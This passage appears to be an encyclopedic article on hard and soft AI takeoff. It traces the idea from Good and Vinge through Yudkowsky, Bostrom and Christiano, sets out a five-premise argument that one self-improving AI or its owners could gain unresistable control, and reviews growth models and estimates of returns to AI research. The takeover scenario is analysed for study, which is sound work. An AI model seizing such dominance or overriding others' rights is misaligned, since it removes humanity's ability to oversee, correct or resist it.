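# Hard and soft takeoff: whether rapid self-improvement by one AI would leave others without rights or survival

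## What hard and soft takeoff mean, and how the argument runs

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, the rise takes minutes to months, too fast for anyone else to correct or match it. In a soft takeoff, it takes years or decades, so other people, companies and governments have time to respond. A hard takeoff is also called a "fast takeoff" or "foom", and a soft takeoff is also called a "slow takeoff".

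People care about the difference mainly because of an old argument that a hard takeoff could put one AI (or whoever commands it) so far ahead that nothing else limits what it does. Humans, other AIs and animals would then keep their rights and their lives only if whoever was ahead wanted them to.

### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wanted it to happen, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". His main condition was that the machine should be docile enough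 to tell people how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought human extinction was one possible result. He said he could offer only analogies for what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and he chose the rise of humans among the other animals.

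### Where the words come from

The word "takeoff" was in use by September 1998, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known proponent of the hard takeoff, wrote in a mailing-list message that enhancing human brains would have "a relatively long takeoff time". He reasoned that brain enhancement is a two-stage cycle, in which technology makes people smarter and the smarter people then have to build better technology. An AI that improves itself has only one stage, an argument that recurs in later debates.

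Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines "hard takeoff" in its glossary as a scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". It is unclear who coined the phrase. In *Re: singularity logic loop* (2002), Yudkowsky quoted a mailing-list contributor who remembered a group at the transhumanist conference Extro-5 comparing "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." The hardest version this contributor knew of took a few minutes, with the AI writing all the remaining software without human guidance.

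Vinge then took up both terms in a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. He described a soft takeoff as a transition lasting years, whose beginning and end might be open to debate. A hard takeoff would take "perhaps less than 100 hours" and come "without obvious precursors", more like an earthquake than a social change. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be hopeful about a hard one. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpted, he sketched how a hard takeoff might start. In his scenario, a research group is trying variations on its general theory when one experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours.

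### Rival definitions

Later authors moved the boundaries. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* predicts a fast, local increase in capability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses three speeds instead of two, as set out in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* changes what the definition measures by proposing a test based on economic growth. *AI Takeoff*, a page on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, uses "hard" in the widest sense.

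| Author | Hard or fast | In between | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | days or hours | | |
| Vinge, 2005 | perhaps under 100 hours | | years |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | weeks or hours | | years or decades |
| Bostrom, 2014 | minutes to days | months or years ("moderate") | decades or centuries |
| Christiano, 2018 | world output doubles within one year before any complete four-year doubling | | a complete four-year doubling comes first |
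| LessWrong | minutes, days or months | | years or decades |

Some of the mismatch is trivial. For example, a takeoff of three weeks falls between Bostrom's "days" and his "months". But a takeoff of two years is soft for Vinge and only moderate for Bostrom, so two people can agree completely about what will happen and still seem to disagree about whether it will be slow.

The argument about rights and survival depends on whether others can respond in time. This is a reason to call a takeoff "hard" even if it takes months, because a legislature usually needs longer than that to pass a major law, and a rival developer that starts from behind may need longer than that to catch up. The cut-off is rough, since a government that had prepared could do more in three months than an unprepared one could in a year.

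Christiano's test is based on the growth of the world economy, not on how long the AI takes to improve. Takeoff is "slow" if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The world economy now grows at roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

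Christiano's test depends on how widely people use AI as well as on how fast it improves. Suppose a company takes an AI from human level to superintelligence over two years, but keeps it inside the laboratory and sells nothing until the end. World output grows at 3 percent a year and then jumps. This takeoff is soft by LessWrong's definition but fast by Christiano's. Conversely, if AI below human level has already doubled the economy over four years, a final three-month climb to superintelligence still counts as slow on Christiano's test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats how fast AI gains capabilities and how fast it transforms society as separate points of disagreement.

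The measured length of a takeoff also depends on when we start counting. An AI is likely to pass humans at different tasks at different times, so "roughly human-level" probably doesn't refer to a single moment. In a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky said he expected an early AI to do arithmetic immensely faster than a person but perhaps do basic scientific research a bit slower. Counting from the first superhuman skill would give a much longer takeoff than counting from the last.

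### How fast, how continuous, how local

The terms "hard" and "soft" also conflate three separate questions. Most of the definitions address the question of speed, which is the calendar time between two levels of ability.

Progress is continuous if ability rises through each intermediate level, even if the whole rise is quick. It is discontinuous if ability jumps, or if the rate of improvement suddenly changes because something that did not work at all begins to work. Vinge's definition included discontinuity, in the phrase "without obvious precursors", as well as the 100 hours. A reader commenting on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), likewise took "hard takeoff" to mean "foom without warning".

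In a local takeoff, the gains stay within one system or project, whereas in a global one they spread through the economy. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which announced a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky, draws the same contrast between a one-project foom and a whole-economy foom. Locality was the heart of his dispute with Hanson, who said in their 2011 debate that they were not really arguing about how fast change might eventually become, but about "how local that rate of change might start".

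Prominent positions combine the answers in different ways. In the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Yudkowsky's hard takeoff and Christiano's slow one both include an intelligence explosion, meaning self-improvement that keeps accelerating. They differ on whether the world changes greatly beforehand, whether development jumps, and whether one project can get massively ahead. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is listed separately, with large changes beforehand and no jump, but with one project still getting massively ahead. The table itself merges two of the questions, because its heading defines "discontinuity" as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which is both a jump and a local gain.

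People who favor one kind of takeoff may still give the other a substantial chance. Christiano is the leading advocate of gradual takeoff, but he puts the probability of a fast one at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The three questions are separate, but their answers affect each other. Commenters on *What I Think, If Not Why* discussed some of the connections. One said that if a foom took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Another thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. A third pointed out that even if the project stayed secret, the longer it took, the more likely it would be that a second AI was taking off somewhere else. On this reasoning, a slower takeoff is less likely to be local, although it still could be.

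### Two test cases

A takeoff could be smooth but take only six months. On an invented scale where 1 is the human level, an AI that started at 1 and doubled its ability every month would reach 64 after six months, and no month would differ in kind from the one before. Vinge's 2005 definition and Yudkowsky's 2008 definition don't cover this case, because six months is longer than hours or weeks but shorter than years. The takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and hard by LessWrong's. Classifying it by Christiano's test requires knowing what the economy did in the preceding years.

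The curve is continuous, so in principle there is warning. But halfway through, at three months, ability has reached only 8, one eighth of its final level. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post had this sort of curve in mind when writing that an AI on an upward-bending path would look unimpressive for most of its ascent, then briefly be celebrated in the news, and then it would be "game over". A smooth curve helps bystanders only if they recognise its early part as the start of a steep rise and can act within weeks.

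The curve alone does not determine whether the smooth case is local. If ability doubles every month, a rival following the same path two months behind always has a quarter of the leader's ability. If ability doubled only every two years, the same lag would leave the rival about 6 percent short. Fast growth can therefore turn an ordinary head start into a large gap without any sudden jump. The example assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader's work, and much of the later disagreement is about whether that is realistic.

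In the opposite case, the takeoff is sudden but shared. For example, someone might publish a training method that makes existing AI systems vastly more capable, and every large developer might have it running within a week. This takeoff would be discontinuous, and extremely hard if measured only by time. But it wouldn't be local, since no developer would gain on any other, so it wouldn't count as hard under definitions that require locality, including Yudkowsky's from 2008 and LessWrong's.

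Vinge had described something similar in 1993, when he wrote that with enough networking it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Hanson gave a more detailed example in 2011, using brain emulation, in which a computer runs a model of a scanned human brain. If scanning were the last part of the technology to be ready, he expected a big consortium to form and pay for the final scan, so that many parties would share in a sudden advance. If researchers learned to model brain cells last, he thought emulation would arrive less predictably and be more disruptive.

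The two cases show that the old argument depends on speed, measured against the time others take to respond, and on the gains being local. A jump in ability would make both more likely, because it would remove the warning and leave rivals with nothing comparable, but the smooth case shows that the argument can work without one. In the sudden but shared case, no single party ends up ahead, so the argument fails. That case could still be dangerous because the AIs as a group might be far ahead of humans as a group, but that danger needs a separate argument.

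### The argument in five premises

1. Self-improvement could be very fast. AI that does the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement) could go from human level to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, before others can respond.
2. One entity could end up far ahead of everyone else as a result.
3. Its lead could become control that nobody can resist. Bostrom's term for a lead of this size is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one that would let its holder achieve complete world domination.
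4. The entity's treatment of others would then depend on its disposition: what it wants, and which restraints it accepts when nobody can make it accept them.
5. A benign disposition is not assured.

Therefore others could lose their rights or their lives.

The first three premises and the conclusion each claim only that something could happen. Even if each step is possible on its own, the whole sequence may not be, because a step might be possible only if the one before it fails. Each premise therefore has to be read as conditional on the earlier ones, as in "if self-improvement is very fast, then one entity could end up far ahead."

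The probability of the conclusion depends on the same chain. Suppose someone gives premises 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one half each, in each case assuming the earlier ones are true, and accepts premise 4 outright. Premise 5 is deliberately weak, so the estimate needs a stronger claim in its place, that the entity in control would actually treat others badly. If that also has a probability of one half, the probability of the bad outcome by this route is one half to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. These numbers are made up, and someone who thinks each step is nearly certain will get a figure close to 1.

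Rejecting premise 1 does not refute the conclusion either. It rules out one way premise 2 could come true, but a company or a state might still get far ahead more slowly, as in Kokotajlo's combination of steady progress and a runaway leader.

The word "rights" in the conclusion can mean moral rights or enforceable rights. A moral right may exist whether or not anything protects it. An enforceable right is a claim that others must respect because violating it would bring a penalty, such as a lawsuit, a strike or a war. If premise 3 is true, nobody can impose such a penalty on the dominant entity, so everyone else loses their enforceable rights against it before it has harmed anyone. They keep their moral rights, but the entity may or may not respect them.

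In his early work, Yudkowsky accepted most of this chain and was hopeful anyway. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he borrowed the word "pedestrians" for people who choose to stay merely human after others have moved on, and he insisted that they "still have rights, even if they lack technology". In his scenario, an AI built to respect each person's will would protect them. He saw no good reason why such an AI should not race to superintelligence, since he thought that power corrupts humans because of how they evolved and that minds in general need not share the flaw. Vinge considered a similarly abrupt transition and wanted a soft takeoff instead. They disagreed largely about premise 5 and about how far good design could secure the AI's disposition, on which everything else would depend.

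### Who the "others" are, and who the "entity" is

Most authors are concerned with what would happen to humans, but the argument applies to anyone who cannot resist the dominant entity. That includes rival AIs that are far enough behind, however far ahead of humans they are. Animals are already in this position, because they cannot enforce rights against humans and are protected only by human sympathy and by laws that humans make and enforce on each other. A hard takeoff would put an AI in the dominant position that humans now hold over animals, and it is not obvious that animals would be worse off.

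Digital minds, meaning minds that run as software and might have experiences of their own, are the least familiar case. In 1993 Vinge worried that human-equivalent minds might be used as components in larger systems, some for nothing more than digital signal processing. In Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario, the dominant AI keeps a presence on Earth partly to stop humans from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it.

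The "single entity" could be an AI acting for itself, or it could be a company, a state, or a few people whom a very capable AI obeys. In the paper on intelligence explosions (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups as well as single intelligences. Vinge's 2005 talk already included several kinds of candidate, with hard takeoffs that begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or as the climax of a military arms race.

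If the AI pursues goals of its own, premise 4 depends on what its training has led it to want. If it reliably obeys its owners, the premise depends on what they want once they no longer need anyone's consent, because an AI that does exactly as they say gives everyone else no protection from them.

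## How self-improvement could speed up, and what would limit it

The first premise of the argument is that self-improvement could be very fast. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reduced the question of speed to a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making an AI system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so a highly recalcitrant system improves only a little even with a lot of work. As an AI gets better at AI research, its own work adds to the optimization power. Past a point Bostrom called the "crossover", the AI supplies most of that power.

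The ratio doesn't predict anything until somebody specifies how its two parts change as the AI improves. Suppose that A stands for the AI's ability, that optimization power grows in proportion to A^p, and that recalcitrance grows in proportion to A^q. The rate of change is then proportional to A^(p − q). Writing r for p − q gives the equation behind many recent models:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which the AI's ability rises, and k is a constant that sets the starting pace. If r is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles its speed of improvement, so ability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If r is below 1, ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The table starts from A = 1, with k = 0.5 per year.

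| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| r = 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| r = 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 16 | 1,600 |

With r = 1.5 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/4)², where t is the time in years. The bracket shrinks to zero as t approaches 4, so A passes every finite number before the end of year four. Mathematicians call such a vertical asymptote a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinity. The claim is only that such a curve might fit much of the rise before growth starts to follow a different pattern.

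In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the same problem as one of returns on reinvestment. He considered how large an AI's next gains would be if it put its gains in thinking power back into AI research. He borrowed the multiplication factor from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. If every improvement to an AI led to further improvements half as large, the total gain would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, never more than twice the first improvement. Yudkowsky called growth with a factor below one an "intelligence fizzle". A factor slightly above one gives an "intelligence combustion", with compound growth like that of the world economy, and a factor far above one gives an explosion.

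One argument that self-improvement would fizzle out is that most search problems are exponentially large, so multiplying computing power by ten adds only a fixed amount to performance. In Yudkowsky's version, an amount of work w yields an improvement of log(w), and reinvesting that improvement yields log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the improvement is 6.908 at first, 6.915 after one reinvestment, and almost unchanged after that.

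Returns can look disappointing or healthy depending on the units, and nobody has agreed on units for intelligence. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing power produces a roughly linear gain in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But as Ord points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which can be used to calculate the odds that one player beats another. On that scale, the same gains are exponential.

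### Where the exponent comes from

To put a value on r, several authors use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The other two symbols represent two kinds of diminishing returns to research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many usually achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 62 percent.

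The exponent β (beta) represents the "fishing-out" effect, in which people find the easy ideas first. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling the level of technology lowers its percentage growth rate by 24 percent.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is less than 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so technology cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past to continued growth in the number of researchers.

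AI could change this because better software would supply more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that it gets out of each unit of computing power (or "compute"). A company with an amount of compute C then has a research workforce of L = CA. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers add more to progress than the growing difficulty of research takes away. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, r is 1.3. If β were 0.9 instead, r would be 0.8 and progress would slow down, even with AI doing all the research.

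The substitution assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI that does the work of another 10. Doubling the AI's efficiency then adds only about 1 percent to the workforce. Once the AI does the work of 10,000, the same doubling nearly doubles the workforce. The feedback may therefore look negligible for years and become strong only around Bostrom's crossover.

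A also measures efficiency here, and Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they don't necessarily get any smarter. He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, because an AI company could also work directly on making the AIs smarter, and would presumably do both.

### Estimates for software

λ and β are hard to measure separately, so researchers usually estimate their ratio, λ/β. They often call this ratio r, the same name as the exponent in the growth equation. The two are different quantities, but both equal 1 when λ equals β. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into the software doubles. At a ratio of 1, doubling the research doubles the output of the AI researchers running on the software, which is just enough to keep growth exponential.

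*Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, describes the usual historical argument for expecting an explosion in AI progress. If algorithms have improved faster than the research input behind them has grown, returns to research appear strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so progress should explode once AI does the research.

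*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this method to recent data. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency at fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got a lower figure in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best data came from computer chess, where they estimated returns of 0.825. At that rate, doubling the research makes the software only about 1.8 times as efficient, so each round of self-improvement is smaller than the last.

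Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expected a stronger loop. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they concluded that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, without new chips.

The table adds two sets of estimates that Tadepalli collected, one by Davidson and Tom Houlden and the other by Ho and Parker Whitfill. The ranges come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable.

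| Source | Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | computer vision | | 0.82–2.42 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | reinforcement learning | | 0.46–3.67 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | solvers for logic problems (SAT) | | 1.28–6.90 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | linear programming | | 0.25–3.10 |
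| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges lie entirely above it. Several of the higher estimates may also be too high, because they come from simply dividing one growth rate by the other. *Estimating Idea Production* found that this method overstates the returns for chess, probably by a lot.

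Even if we knew the ratio exactly, we could not work out the speed from it alone. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.83, or from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 if researchers working in parallel mostly duplicate each other's work. Starting from A = 1 and k = 0.5 as before, the singularity comes in year 12 with the first pair of values and in year 40 with the second. Limits on parallel work, the subject of Epoch AI's title, could therefore delay an explosion by decades without preventing it.

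In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined whether the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself. They assumed that research effort and software efficiency had each tripled every year, so that tripling effort triples efficiency. They estimated that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which requires about 15 percent more effort per point. They estimated an increase of about 9 percent per point, or about 1.9-fold over seven points, using AI company staff's reports of how much AI helps them, which they think are exaggerated. They concluded that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

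### Work that AI cannot speed up

Most of these estimates assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labor has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. The main estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint.

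In simulations that varied all the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The capability estimate also assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a skilled human. If some short tasks need a kind of judgment that AI lacks, they could delay research longer than the model predicts.

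If AI helps with some parts of AI development more than others, it can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process may speed up dramatically for a while. But even if the process eventually needs no compute, overall efficiency only doubles, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

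### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need a lot of chips. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no new chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results, or they might get by with fewer, smaller and better-designed experiments.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a research process gives equal weight to compute and labor, and labor grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labor can more than double it.

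Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this to an explosion that comes from software alone. If σ is above 1, λ must still be larger than β. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually make almost no difference, so an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

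Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to falling prices by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute can easily replace labor. With this approach, they estimated σ at 2.58, well above the threshold.

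Their alternative version accounts for the growing size of the leading models. An experiment that was informative for a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times larger, so this version counts how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

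| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give conflicting results in every check, and the choice between them affects the conclusion more than any of the data does. The optimistic version is also less certain than its main estimate suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, though 1 is still within the margin of error.

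The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 percent of the compute for research and development and final training runs took 10 percent. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant over the years, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed. The near-frontier estimate would be affected more, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

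Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but any quality above the amount of compute has no effect. With 10 units of compute, raising the quality from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. Tadepalli's simulations leave out both this limit and the shortage of compute for experiments, so the 49 percent covers only one of the ways compute might slow progress.

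AI could relieve a shortage of compute by designing better chips or by helping to make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds of about 50 percent that the software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65 percent for the chip technology loop and 80 percent for the chip production loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors help each other and part of the growing output is spent on more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

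These wider loops make an eventual acceleration more likely, but they take longer than a software change because they involve laboratories and chip factories.

### How long one loop takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI became slightly better at research every instant and immediately used the gain. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time" and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

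Suppose each generation of an AI adds the square of its current ability. If it improves continuously, so that dA/dt = A², an AI that starts at 1 reaches infinity at time 1. If each generation takes a year instead, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite after any number of years. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many generations before then.

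A singularity is possible only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they are a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on, infinitely many generations fit into one year. If they are a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each generation gains. If the times do shrink fast enough, the gains can be small, provided they add up without limit.

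Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how much generation time matters, even without a singularity. In the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the multiplication factor was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

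Ord's main example of a shrinking generation time comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on, until they reach a singularity at the end of year four. But each doubling might have a minimum time, such as three months if a factory needs that long to make new chips.

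| Doublings completed | Speed relative to the start | Year reached without a floor | Year reached with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 9 | 512 | 3.99 | 5 |

The floor removes the singularity. At the end of year four, when speed would become infinite in the original version, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase every year.

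Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model within seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. If the model itself stays the same, he expects such quick gains to run out soon.

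### Ceilings and phases

Ability may also have a ceiling. The standard way to model one is to add a term that slows growth as A approaches a maximum M:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/M

If M is 1,000, growth at A = 10 is only 1 percent slower than without the ceiling. At A = 500 it is 50 percent slower, and at A = 1,000 it stops. So a ceiling can be very hard to detect in the data until A gets fairly close to it.

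Ord lists several possible ceilings on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a limit far below what physics allows, and the available training data leaves out a lot of what people know. The AI that starts the process may also have flaws that stop the process earlier. Premise 1 depends on whether the lowest of these ceilings is far above human ability. Good's original argument did not settle this, and an explosion that stalled slightly above the human level would not produce superintelligence.

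Ord combines the two kinds of limit into a four-phase rise that he finds plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and progress becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, the curve flattens as A approaches its ceiling.

### Why a hard takeoff needs no singularity

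Exponential growth is enough for a hard takeoff if the doublings are short, as in the earlier example of an AI that doubles its ability every month. Suppose, for illustration, that human level in Solomonoff's example is a speed of 16 and superintelligence is 1,024. The climb between them takes a year and a half with the three-month floor, but about 14 weeks with a one-week floor. Only the one-week floor gives a hard takeoff, though neither version has a singularity.

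An equation with a singularity can also describe slow progress. If r is 1.5 but k is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the AI takes 30 years to become 16 times as capable as it was at the start, although the last part of the rise would still be abrupt if nothing interrupted it. Ord adds that self-improvement could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve, because a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

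Measuring r more precisely would be of limited help in predicting an explosion. In the first table of this section, the AIs with r = 0.5 and r = 1 are both at about 1.6 after one year, and the one headed for a singularity is only at 1.8. Noisy measurements could easily miss such a difference. Even a perfect measurement would cover only the levels of ability AI has reached so far, but an explosion also depends on the returns at higher levels. Returns might be strong up to A = 100 and weak afterwards, or the reverse.

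Ord points out that progress can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. This would happen if growth were 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and kept rising in this pattern. He still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how quickly generation times are falling and how far they can fall. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report generation times.

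## The main arguments for and against a hard takeoff

The equations are not enough to determine how fast a takeoff would be, because nobody has measured the returns to AI research beyond the abilities of existing AI. People on both sides therefore also compare AI with evolution, earlier inventions and existing industries. Yudkowsky and Christiano went through many of these comparisons in September 2021, when they argued for hours on a chat server about Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*.

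### Apes and humans

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and share an ancestor that lived about seven million years ago, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly change what it can do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second produced a species that developed mathematics and nuclear weapons. AI developers who keep enlarging their systems might likewise see many ordinary improvements before getting abilities of a different kind.

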